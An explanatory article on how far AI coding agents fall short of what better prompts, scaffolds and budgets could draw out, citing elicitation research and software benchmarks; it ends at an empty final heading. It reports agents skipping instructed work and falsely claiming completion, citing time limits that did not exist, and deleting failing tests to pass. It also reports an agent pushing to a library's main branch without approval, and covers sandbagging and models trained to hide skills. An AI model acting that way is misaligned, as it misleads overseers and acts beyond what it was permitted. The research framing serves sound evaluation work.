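# Underelicitation of AI models on software tasks, and elicitation by the model itself

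## What does it mean for a model to be underelicited?

An AI model is underelicited on a task when it achieves much less under ordinary instructions than it would with better instructions, better tools, a larger budget or closer supervision. Elicitation means getting a trained model to show a capability it has. The word is common among people who test models for dangerous capabilities, because a tester who underelicits a model will underestimate the risk it poses. The same problem affects anyone who wants useful work from a model, including software work.

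Suppose a developer asks a coding model to move a large program from one database library to another. The old library appears in 140 files. The model converts 60 of them, runs the tests for those 60, and reports that the migration is complete. The developer asks whether it really finished. The model searches the code again, finds the remaining 80 files and converts 55 of them. The developer's question contained no information about either library or the code, so the model could have converted those 55 files the first time. These numbers are invented, but Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an essay on software engineering (SWE) and the pace of AI progress, describes this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model kept skipping large parts of its research projects until the essay's author changed the prompts and the software around it.

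The coding model in the example works as an agent, which means it repeatedly takes an action with a tool, such as editing a file or running a command, reads the result and picks the next action. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, provides the tools, memory and instructions, and sets the rules for continuing or stopping. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window, and 140 files plus a record of every edit may well exceed it. The scaffold can then replace the working history with a summary so the agent can continue (compaction), or end that instance of the agent and start a new one from the files and a summary (a handoff). The inference budget is the money, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that the model may use on the task. Early stopping means ending a task while instructed work is undone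 and budget remains, as the model did after file 60.

Agents get many of their working habits from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The library migration is an easy-to-verify task, since the agent can easily check its result as it works by running tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would take to do it, as a member of its staff explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in that human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Measuring it requires choosing a scaffold and a budget, so a time horizon describes a model together with those choices. Self-elicitation is when a model raises its own performance, or that of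 other instances of itself, without a human steering the work.

### The gap and the ceiling

Default performance is what a model achieves with an ordinary instruction in an ordinary product or scaffold. Let S(m, B) stand for the model's average score on a set of tasks when someone runs it with method m and lets it spend at most B on each task. A method is any combination of prompt, tools, scaffold and further training. Let d be the default method, and let E be a stated list of methods that includes d. The elicitation gap is the best score on the list minus the default score, at the same budget:

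gap(E, B) = [maximum of S(m, B) over all m in E] − S(d, B)

Take an invented team with 50 migration tasks, each with a set of tests that decides whether the agent passed. The team runs four methods at three budgets and gets these pass rates:

| Method | $5 per task | $20 per task | $100 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default instruction | 32% | 36% | 36% |
| Prompt with a list of acceptance criteria | 40% | 46% | 48% |
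| Scaffold that sends the agent back until the tests pass | 38% | 58% | 68% |
| The same scaffold plus a reviewer | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Elicitation gap | 8 points | 26 points | 40 points |

A reviewer is a separate model instance that checks the agent's work. With a $5 budget, adding a reviewer lowers the score because it uses money the agent needed, and the plain prompt scores best. The gap is widest at $100, although the default score is the same as at $20 because the agent stops early and leaves the extra money unspent. A claim that a model is underelicited by 26 points therefore needs to include the budget and the list of methods.

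The capability ceiling is the best score that any permitted method could get from the model at a given budget. The team tried four of an unlimited number of methods, so, sampling error aside, its 62% at $20 is a lower bound on the ceiling. Further testing can raise that lower bound but can't establish an upper bound. For example, if a colleague later fine-tunes the model (trains it further on examples of the work) and reaches 70%, the measured gap grows from 26 points to 34, even though the model's default performance hasn't changed.

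A model's ceiling also depends on the budget and the permitted methods. With an unlimited budget, almost any model has a ceiling near 100% on a task with an automatic checker. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts (1 − 0.99^500). Without a limit on methods, one could paste the finished code into the prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. The model possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single words from French, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French–English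 dictionary. This definition excludes abilities that only fine-tuning brings out, so two teams can disagree about what the same model can do without either being mistaken, if only one of them allows fine-tuning.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures a simple case in which the elicitation methods are rewordings of the question. The paper compares the share of benchmark questions that a model answers correctly in the original wording with the share it answers correctly under at least one paraphrase. It also counts the questions that a model gets right reliably. The gap between what a model gets right reliably and what it gets right under at least one wording tended to be widest for middling models and narrower for strong ones, but it remained even at high accuracy. The "at least one" figure somewhat overstates what the models can do, because it uses the best wording for each question,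 which no user could pick without knowing the answer, and because more wordings give more chances to be right by luck.

Researchers have also measured such gains by how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made these estimates from other papers' results. They estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase, but they had little confidence in any single estimate.

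### Telling inability from poor elicitation

A low score has three possible explanations. The model may be unable to do the task, it may have the ability but nobody has yet elicited it, or it may be underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

The simplest way to tell whether a model is incapable of a task or just poorly elicited is to make a change that gives it no information about the task, such as asking "did you finish?", allowing a larger budget, or adding a scaffold rule that prevents the agent from ending the run while tests fail. If the score goes up, the model could do more than it had shown. A higher score after a hint about where the bug is would be much weaker evidence, because finding the bug may have been the hard part.

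If further elicitation doesn't raise a model's score, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a lack of capability is difficult to show, because a prompt that nobody has found might do better. Evidence of inability can accumulate, but it can't prove the point. The case is stronger when several different methods fail with budget left over, and when the transcripts show the agent attempting the hard part and getting it wrong, since an underelicited agent would have skipped it.

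A Redwood Research essay describes both kinds of limit on the same projects. Better prompting and better coordination of several agents mostly stopped Opus 4.5 from skipping work. But models still made somewhat bad choices and mistook weak results for good ones, and this poor judgment became the biggest remaining obstacle. The essay also considers whether METR's time horizons are low only because its scaffolds are too simple. It concludes that better scaffolds might help moderately, but that models face real capability limits on much of what remains unsolved in METR's tasks. This is one practitioner's judgment from hands-on work, without a controlled comparison. The essay is more definite that scaffolds matter most on tasks large enough to fill a third or more of the context window.

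### Experiments with a known ceiling

Nobody knows an ordinary model's ceiling, the highest score it could reach, so nobody can say what fraction of it a method has recovered. Researchers can solve this problem by building a model whose ceiling they know in advance. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not. On code, for instance, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to answer only as well as Pythia-1B, a far smaller model, unless it saw the password. The score with the password is the ceiling, and they then tried to restore that score without using the password.

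Fine-tuning recovered the hidden performance with surprisingly few demonstrations. On tasks that call for a long written answer, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, whereas multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, the locked model ended up better than that model but short of its own full performance. If good demonstrations were missing but the experimenters could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance, provided the demonstrations it started from were not too poor.

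Skills hidden by password-locking may be easy to recover, however. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) adapted circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal representations on chosen inputs, to make models that hide a skill more robustly than ordinary password-locked ones. They tried to recover the skill from both kinds of model with prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs but leaves its parameters unchanged.

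On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the true capability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the skill of the circuit-broken models. Combinations of techniques seemed to do better than single ones. Hofstätter's team concludes that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can. The code result matters most for software because it shows that a model can have a programming skill that a competent team's prompts and steering methods do not reach. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the experimenters deliberately created the obstacle and made it hard to remove. A coding agent that stops at file 60 may need only a reminder.

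### How little training it takes

When fine-tuning brings out a skill, the model may already have had it or may have just learned it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) investigates this by training only a few randomly chosen parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, out of the billions in a language model. It measures how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this recovers. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between parameters trained and gap recovered across task types, model families and model sizes, including reasoning models. A hundred parameters can hold very little new knowledge, so training them probably gives access to knowledge already in the model.

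That experiment started with a model fresh from pretraining, before the training that turns it into a product. Commercial coding agents have already had that later training, so the percentage from the experiment does not apply to them. How far pretrained models lag also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares them with the best performance that later training reaches at the same compute. It finds that they are close on a benchmark that mostly tests knowledge, but substantially behind on hard mathematics and on following instructions.

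A second measure counts information instead of parameters. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical if one compares only what the models do at the start. They propose to look at the course of training. Before the model learns from example i, record how badly it predicts the right answer, as a loss ℓᵢ in bits. When training is over, measure the final model's average loss L on new examples. The excess description length is the sum of the differences over all n examples:

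EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

If four examples give losses of 6, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and the final model averages 1 bit on new examples, the EDL is 5 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 6 bits. A model that becomes good at a task after absorbing six bits must have had nearly all of the skill beforehand. *Bits That Count*, a paper at the ICML conference in 2026, applied the measure to real models and found that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. Elicitation often took only a few bits from a single example. However, a model also absorbs a quick burst of information when it merely learns the expected answer format. The tasks the paper names range from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning and don't include long software jobs. The method also requires access to training, which users of coding products seldom have.

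### Running an elicitation experiment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers current elicitation methods often inconsistent and hard to transfer from one model or task to another. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the checklist the institute used to standardise these experiments across its areas of work. It covers prompts that encourage planning or splitting up a task, tools such as a command line or internet access, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another's work.

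In the checklist's part on experimental design, researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test material out of the material they tune on. They report results in a common format, including failures, so that colleagues do not repeat them. In the part on craft, they find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might still help. AISI treats some of the part on craft as evolving norms, and describes elicitation as "part science, part craft".

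Keeping tuning and testing apart matters more than it may seem, because the gap formula takes a maximum, and the maximum of several noisy scores runs high. Suppose ten prompts all have a true pass rate of 40% and a team tries each on 50 tasks. If the results vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 50% on average, and the team will report a gain of ten points that does not exist. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on AISI's protocol, calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three sets with no items in common:

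- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, which nobody looks at until tuning is over

The network offers the percentages as a rule of thumb, but in small task collections they can leave too few evaluation tasks for a precise estimate. The hypothetical team would have about 12 of its 50 tasks left for evaluation. At a pass rate of 60%, the standard error on 12 tasks is about 14 points, more than half of the team's 26-point gap.

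The same guidance recommends that evaluators record which settings they tried and discarded, and report the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. It also warns that scores can be too low or too high. A provider may serve a degraded version of a model, with a shorter context or lower numerical precision, which lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. A model may also pass by deleting a failing test or finding a solution file left in the test environment, and a method that encourages this will look like excellent elicitation. Agent evaluations are outside the guidance's formal scope, though many of its practices apply to them.

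### When elicitation bounds risk

A safety case needs an upper bound on the harm a model will do, but elicitation gives only a lower bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the assumptions needed to get from one to the other. An evaluator chooses a measure of risk, builds a test task that resembles it, elicits the best performance on that task, and extrapolates to the real setting. The result is an upper bound only if the elicitation gets at least as much out of the model as anyone or anything will in deployment.

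When the concern is a human adversary, the testers must be at least as skilled and well resourced as the outsiders they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors may well outmatch a lone attacker, but no team can stand in for the whole research community, which will keep inventing better scaffolds and training methods. Redwood Research therefore proposes repeating the tests as methods improve, which works only while the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still respond. AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing power, each of whom has a different E and B in the gap formula.

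The other worry is that something in the deployment will elicit more capability from the model than the test did. An evaluator who relies on prompting has to argue that the list of ways the model might underperform is complete enough, that general training in helpfulness has removed most of them, and that the rest are unlikely. An evaluator who relies on fine-tuning needs training tasks that provoke the same underperformance as the test tasks, a training signal that penalises it, and training that actually removes it.

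Any of these can fail for ordinary reasons. Good demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few. Human demonstrations may also teach the wrong approach. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did, so an agent trained to copy the humans might lose the habit that makes it effective. Experiments with password-locked models help check the argument, but in all of them the developers deliberately created the underperformance. They can also confirm recovery only up to a level of performance already observed. If a model has abilities that no known method brings out, no one can build a test that would reveal the shortfall.

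## How large is the gap on software tasks?

Scores on software tasks rise when the agent has a larger budget, a better prompt or scaffold, or a task whose result it can check more easily, and people who report large gains often mix up these three causes. In the library migration, the developer could let the agent spend $100 instead of $20, or add a rule that the run continues while any file still imports the old library. Or the program might come with thousands of tests that fail whenever a conversion goes wrong. Budget and scaffold are B and m in the gap formula, but easy checking is a property of the task, so a high score on a well-tested program is weak evidence about how underelicited the same model is on a poorly tested one.

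### Months of work from two hours of guidance

The largest estimate comes from Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 Redwood Research essay on massive software tasks. Greenblatt built a scaffold that coordinates several agents and ran it on two projects, each of which he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He names Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 among the models he was using at the time. The agents did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though the code quality was low. One project matched or beat a large closed-source product in some respects, but had bugs and lacked features. The other looked likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind.

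Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, which metrics to use and what infrastructure to build on, and he reused much of it for other tasks. He also had to remind the agents of their priorities and nudge them to keep going.

He used these projects and similar demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, to estimate a time horizon for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. As of March 2026, he put the 50% horizon between a month and several years. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite of tasks. He had expected a factor of 4, and he considers a factor well above 100 plausible. If a model's horizon on METR's suite were 10 hours, a factor of 20 would put its horizon on these easily checked tasks at 200 hours, or five working weeks. He thinks the horizon at 90% reliability is much shorter.

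All these numbers are one person's judgement. Greenblatt has not disclosed what the two projects were, so nobody else can check how many months of work the agents did. He also does not describe running the same projects in an ordinary coding product.

### Writing tests and improving against them

Greenblatt attributes the long horizon to a loop. The agent first writes a test suite or benchmark for the program it has to build. Then it changes the program, runs the tests, reads the failures and fixes what it can, repeating this until the budget runs out. A bad early decision rarely ruins the project, because a later round of tests exposes it.

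Testing and retrying matter a great deal on a large project. Take a hypothetical program with 200 parts, each of which the agent gets right 97% of the time. Without checks, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.97^200, or about 0.2%. If tests expose every failure and the agent can try each part up to three times, a part stays broken only when all three attempts fail, so the chance that everything works rises to (1 − 0.03^3)^200, or about 99.5%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. However, an agent that has misunderstood the specification will fail the same way three times, and tests that it wrote from the same misunderstanding will pass. Greenblatt suggests having several agents write separate sets of tests to make this less likely.

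The factor of 20 compares a model's results on two different kinds of task, so it is not an elicitation gap, which the formula defines for a fixed set of tasks. Greenblatt attributes most of the difference to the type of task. The tasks in METR's suite that models still fail are harder to check, harder to improve step by step and less typical of software engineering. Easy checking also helps during training, because an AI company can train a model on tasks that a program can score. Part of the long horizon may therefore be extra capability on this kind of work, which no scaffold would transfer to other tasks.

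Greenblatt thinks performance depends more on whether the agent can check its work than on whether a trainer can. In his ranking, performance drops a lot from tasks the agent can check as it works to tasks that only a trainer or evaluator can readily check, and much less from there to tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

In the Redwood Research essay, he reports that the results of several runs were "surprisingly invariant" to changes in prompts and scaffold settings. Yet he also holds that basic scaffolds are not enough to bring out these abilities, and he raised his estimate of how much could be gained from better scaffolds. Both can be true if most of the gain comes from having a scaffold that keeps the model working, and little from tuning that scaffold. This explanation would also fit his threshold of about a third of the context window, which a small task never reaches.

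### What a large budget buys

*MirrorCode* is a public benchmark with budgets large enough for projects of this kind. Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, developed it with METR. An agent has to rewrite a complete program without seeing its source code. It can run the original on any input and observe the output, and it also has the documentation and some example tests. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools, and each comes with hundreds to thousands of tests.

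To solve a task, the new program must print exactly what the original prints on every test. The agent never sees about a third of the tests, so it cannot pass by storing the answers in a table. Epoch AI runs the models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a file editor and compaction. The scaffold also has a tool that scores the current code on the visible tests without ending the session, so much of Greenblatt's loop is already built in.

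Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 a task. Claude Opus 4.7 reimplemented gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. A $10 cap would have stopped the run after 4% of that spending. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so strictly speaking they do not solve the task. On one of the largest tasks, a single run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human intervention.

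When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with a solve rate of 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, and even failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes further results from the developers. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one run passed every test, and for four more the best run passed over 99%. The models had most trouble with ruff, a Python code checker and formatter. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

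Epoch AI warns that later scores on its running leaderboard are not directly comparable with those in the MirrorCode paper. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows 10 billion tokens and seven days for each attempt, while most attempts in the paper had one billion tokens and no time limit.

All the target programs are open source, so the models have probably seen much of the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation. Models solved several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they appeared to have memorised. This suggests that memorisation does not explain most of the results, though Epoch AI does not rule out that it contributes.

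MirrorCode makes a strong case that a test with a spending cap of a few dollars underestimates what a model can do on a program of this size. It is weaker evidence that better scaffolds matter, since a simple one was enough for work that takes people weeks. Greenblatt, however, thinks better scaffolds and prompts would further raise performance on such tasks.

However, using more tokens does not always help. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising Opus 4.5's token budget from 8 million to 32 million per task barely changed its time horizon. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, reports that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it covers, but that this number grew over time.

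Very long runs can also fail. SWE-Marathon is a benchmark of long tasks, such as building a copy of Slack. The average trial used 31 million tokens, but the best combination of model and coding tool, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, solved only 26% of the tasks, according to a summary by ZenML, a maker of machine-learning tools.

### Scaffolds compared on the same tasks

Measuring what a scaffold contributes requires running the same model on the same tasks in two scaffolds. METR did this because critics suspected that its time horizons were too low. It normally uses one of two general scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. In Triframe, an adviser instance of the model plans before every step, several instances propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the agent carries out the highest-rated one. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have much longer prompts,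 and their makers have optimised them for their own models, so one would expect those models to perform better in them.

METR found that Claude Code and Codex did not significantly lengthen models' time horizons compared with ReAct and Triframe. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe, then compared the time horizons by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the result many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is no better than chance. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe, METR's own scaffold, may have been slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier checks on a few other Anthropic and OpenAI models had found no major improvement either.

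The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively and METR ran them without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted it. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan, but submitted it anyway. METR thought that extra prompting against giving up early could make the agents moderately better. It also doubted that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might suit Codex better, would more than double the time horizon, though a gain of just under double would still matter a great deal in practice.

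A newer comparison uses much larger programs. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Lolbench*, collected 100 substantial changes to 29 software systems such as CPython and Kubernetes. The agent starts from a human-written proposal of about 5,000 words, which describes what the change should do and its high-level design, and from the code as it stood before the change. On average the code runs to 2.4 million lines and the human developers' change to about 5,500. The agent has to work out where the change belongs, and it has no ready-made tests for the new behaviour. Peng and colleagues ran six models in five scaffolds, with one attempt per task. Claude Opus 5 did best:

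| Scaffold, with Opus 5 | Tasks resolved | Proposal sections completed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14% | 26.3% | $15.30 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14% | 20.5% | $43.60 |
| Pi | 13% | 21.0% | $39.70 |
| OpenCode | 10% | 16.2% | $18.60 |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source scaffold, resolved equally many tasks, but mini-SWE-agent cost 2.8 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. Whether this counts as a gap depends on the budget. A team with $50 per task would resolve as many tasks with either scaffold, but with $15 per task it would probably resolve fewer with mini-SWE-agent. The four-point difference between the best and worst scaffolds could easily be due to chance, since there were only 100 tasks and one attempt at each.

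Partial progress varied more across scaffolds. Opus 5 completed ten percentage points more of the proposals' sections in Claude Code than in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed the largest share in its own maker's product, with 13.6% in Codex compared with 7.1% to 9.1% in the other scaffolds. However, it fully resolved slightly fewer tasks in Codex than in two of the others.

Changing the model made a larger difference than changing the scaffold. Peng and colleagues compared the four models they could run in all five scaffolds. These models did not include Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The relative spread in completed sections averaged 62% between models in the same scaffold and 24% between scaffolds with the same model.

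METR and Peng's team compared competent general-purpose scaffolds with one another, so their results limit how much a user can expect to gain from switching products. Neither tested the kind of scaffold that Greenblatt wrote, so the results don't show how much a scaffold built for one very large project would add.

### Whether the long runs succeed because the work divides easily

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter objects that MirrorCode's target programs are mostly collections of standard, standalone functions with countless examples in the training data. Rebuilding such a program, the reader argues, takes many small, familiar steps and little architecture. If so, a 14-hour run shows that the model can do a short task several hundred times, and the model would still fail at a project of the same length with tightly connected parts.

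Greenblatt accepts part of this objection. He writes that concurrent, distributed and algorithm-heavy systems are substantially harder to build step by step, and that much other software is a large number of separate chores. This limits how far his horizon estimate extends. Epoch AI, however, says that an agent without the source code has to devise a structure for the whole program and cannot translate it piece by piece. Opus 4.7 also rebuilt pkl, a configuration language that Clark lists at 61,000 lines of code. Many parts of a language have to fit together for it to work, so the objection seems too strong for that program.

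LoLBench gives the objection more support. Agents there failed most often by changing some of the right files and modules but missing others. To see how much this mattered, Peng and colleagues gave the agents a file tree and a description of the programming interfaces, both derived from the human developers' solution. The share of tasks resolved rose from 14% to 34% for Opus 5 in Claude Code, from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and from 1% to 17% for DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode.

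Those gains do not measure underelicitation, because the additions gave away part of the answer. They suggest that the models can write much of the code once they know which parts of the system to change. A person who knows the system well could often supply this information, but an agent working alone has to find it. LoLBench also differs from MirrorCode in its budgets and in how easily the agent can check its work, so comparing their scores can't show how much of the difference comes from divisibility. An experiment could measure this by keeping the budget and the tests fixed and varying only how strongly the parts of the program depend on one another.

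### Code that passes tests but is not ready to use

Most of these scores measure whether code passes tests, which is only part of what a developer wants. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed. None could be merged without changes. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and most also had faults in documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of these four, on tasks that had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

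Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, the sample was small, and the two projects have unusually high standards. METR also did little elicitation beyond spending a few hours on the instructions. It did not determine whether better prompts would have fixed the faults, though a one-line reminder about documentation or tests might address many of them.

The gap between working code and acceptable code persisted in 2026. Senior SWE-Bench, hosted by Snorkel, reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which takes account of a judge's score for taste and design preferences specific to each task. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the best basic rate in July 2026, at 56.8%, but a tasteful rate of only 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 had a lower basic rate, 46.5%, but the best tasteful rate, 29.1%. Later that month, Ehrenberg (2026) introduced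 three trials per model and a panel of models as judges, and Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then tied at 34.7%. Because the method changed, the increase from 29.1% is not a clean measure of progress.

A scaffold that keeps an agent working until the tests pass could therefore raise the basic rate without raising the tasteful rate. Greenblatt found low code quality even on his well-specified projects. He later developed methods that he thinks would have made most of the code acceptable, so underelicitation may explain some of the low quality.

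### Small, large and hard-to-check tasks

On tasks that fit well within a context window, switching from one competent scaffold to another gains little. METR's comparison suggests the gap is near zero for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with a budget of millions of tokens, though noise could hide a modest difference. A poor scaffold or a very small token budget could still lower the score substantially.

The gap is probably large on big projects whose results an agent can easily check, but its size in percentage points is uncertain. Opus 4.7 could hardly have rebuilt gotree on a $10 budget, and Greenblatt's agents skipped large parts of their work until he changed the prompts and the scaffold. Neither case includes a comparison between a default run and the best run at the same budget. The factor of 20 is not a good estimate of the gap either, because it mostly reflects the kind of task.

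For large changes that an agent can't easily check, current evidence supports a small gap between ready-made scaffolds. For Opus 5 on LoLBench, the gap is at most four points in resolved tasks and about ten in completed sections. The full gap could be much larger. But the 20 points that Opus 5 gained from the file tree and interface descriptions came from information that a developer would have to supply, and neither a larger budget nor a reminder to continue is known to replace it.

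## When do coding agents stop too early, and when too late?

A larger budget helps only if the agent keeps doing useful work, and agents can misjudge when to stop, quitting too early or too late. The agent in the library migration stopped too early, with 80 files still to convert. It would have stopped too late if it had converted every file, passed every test and then spent another $50 rereading code that was already correct.

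### Skipped work on large projects

Greenblatt describes early stopping in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay based mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left out some of what he had asked for and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, especially when it wasn't obvious at a glance whether they were complete. Its final report listed everything it had done, sometimes with check marks, and omitted or played down the rest.

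This also happened on a small research project. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5, in Claude Code with its default settings, to reproduce a paper on the reversal curse (a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A") and to try some further tests. He told the model it was working autonomously and should be thorough. It still often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its output.

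The model usually gave no reason for leaving something out. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the model called the missing part future work or a documented limitation, or cited a time constraint that did not exist. Even a hint from a human user worked much better. When Greenblatt asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not.

He has also given agents exact conditions for stopping. After a while without progress, some agents checked the condition, found it was not met, and stopped anyway. He thinks they would have made more progress if they had continued.

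Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context window of 200,000 tokens ran out. Opus 4.6, which has a window of a million tokens, still tended to stop early, at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Greenblatt found this much less of an obstacle, because the problem began later and the window was five times as large. He doesn't know whether Opus 4.6 would behave as badly as Opus 4.5 close to its limit, because it seldom gets there in his scaffold.

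All this is one expert's experience, and his use of the models is unusual. He gives them very hard tasks, often ones that are difficult to check, and leaves them to run unsupervised for a long time. He expects people who work closely with a model on typical software tasks to see much less of this behaviour. He also gave about a 70% chance that the wider pattern of sloppy and oversold work would shrink greatly within a year, and he was more confident that early stopping would improve than that overselling would.

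Other users have had the opposite problem, with agents acting before anyone approved. A bot running on Opus 4.6 asked a developer of AI weather models for approval to rerun an analysis. The developer replied "bye for now I'm busy", and the bot took this as permission and went ahead. A colleague of the developer saw Opus 4.5 discover that a library lacked a feature, copy the library, push a change to its main branch and reinstall it, all without asking. The developer concedes that some of the instructions were ambiguous, but the models clearly aren't reluctant to act in general. In these short exchanges they took an obvious next step without approval, whereas Greenblatt's agents skipped difficult steps that he had explicitly ordered.

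### Agents that finish early or wait for a reply

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long et al., 2025) measures such behaviour across many models with 104 tasks. In each task, the agent starts with an empty folder and a requirements document of about 18,800 tokens, and has to build a complete, installable Python library. The tests that score the library come from the real project that the document describes, and the agent never sees them. There is no limit on the number of turns it can take.

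Ding and colleagues define early termination as calling a "finish" tool before the 100th turn. In a non-finish, the agent never calls the tool, and the session ends because the agent is waiting for a user or reaches a system timeout.

| Model | Early termination | Non-finish | Average turns | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 | 21.7% |
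| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 181 | 37.0% |

GPT-5 tended to set up part of the library and then ask whether it should proceed, but no user was there to answer. METR saw similar behavior when it ran GPT-5 in Codex. With a developer present, a one-word reply might be enough to restart the work, so the non-finish rate is a better measure of how GPT-5 performs alone than of how it performs with a developer.

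The 100-turn threshold is a poor test of whether an agent stopped too early. The original projects range from 300 to 120,000 lines of code, and a good agent could finish a small one in far fewer than 100 turns. The number of turns needed also depends on the model's pace. GPT-5's early-termination rate looks low mainly because it called the finish tool on only about 16 of the 104 tasks. About 14 of those calls came before turn 100.

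For Sonnet 4, the threshold probably errs the other way. Sonnet 4 worked for much longer, so it had no early terminations, and it declared about 98% of its libraries finished. Yet only five of the 104 passed every test. It may have left work undone at turn 180, or it may have written everything and made mistakes that it couldn't detect. Counting turns can't distinguish these two cases. It would be better to compare each library with its requirements document and count the missing functions.

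### How runs of several hours end

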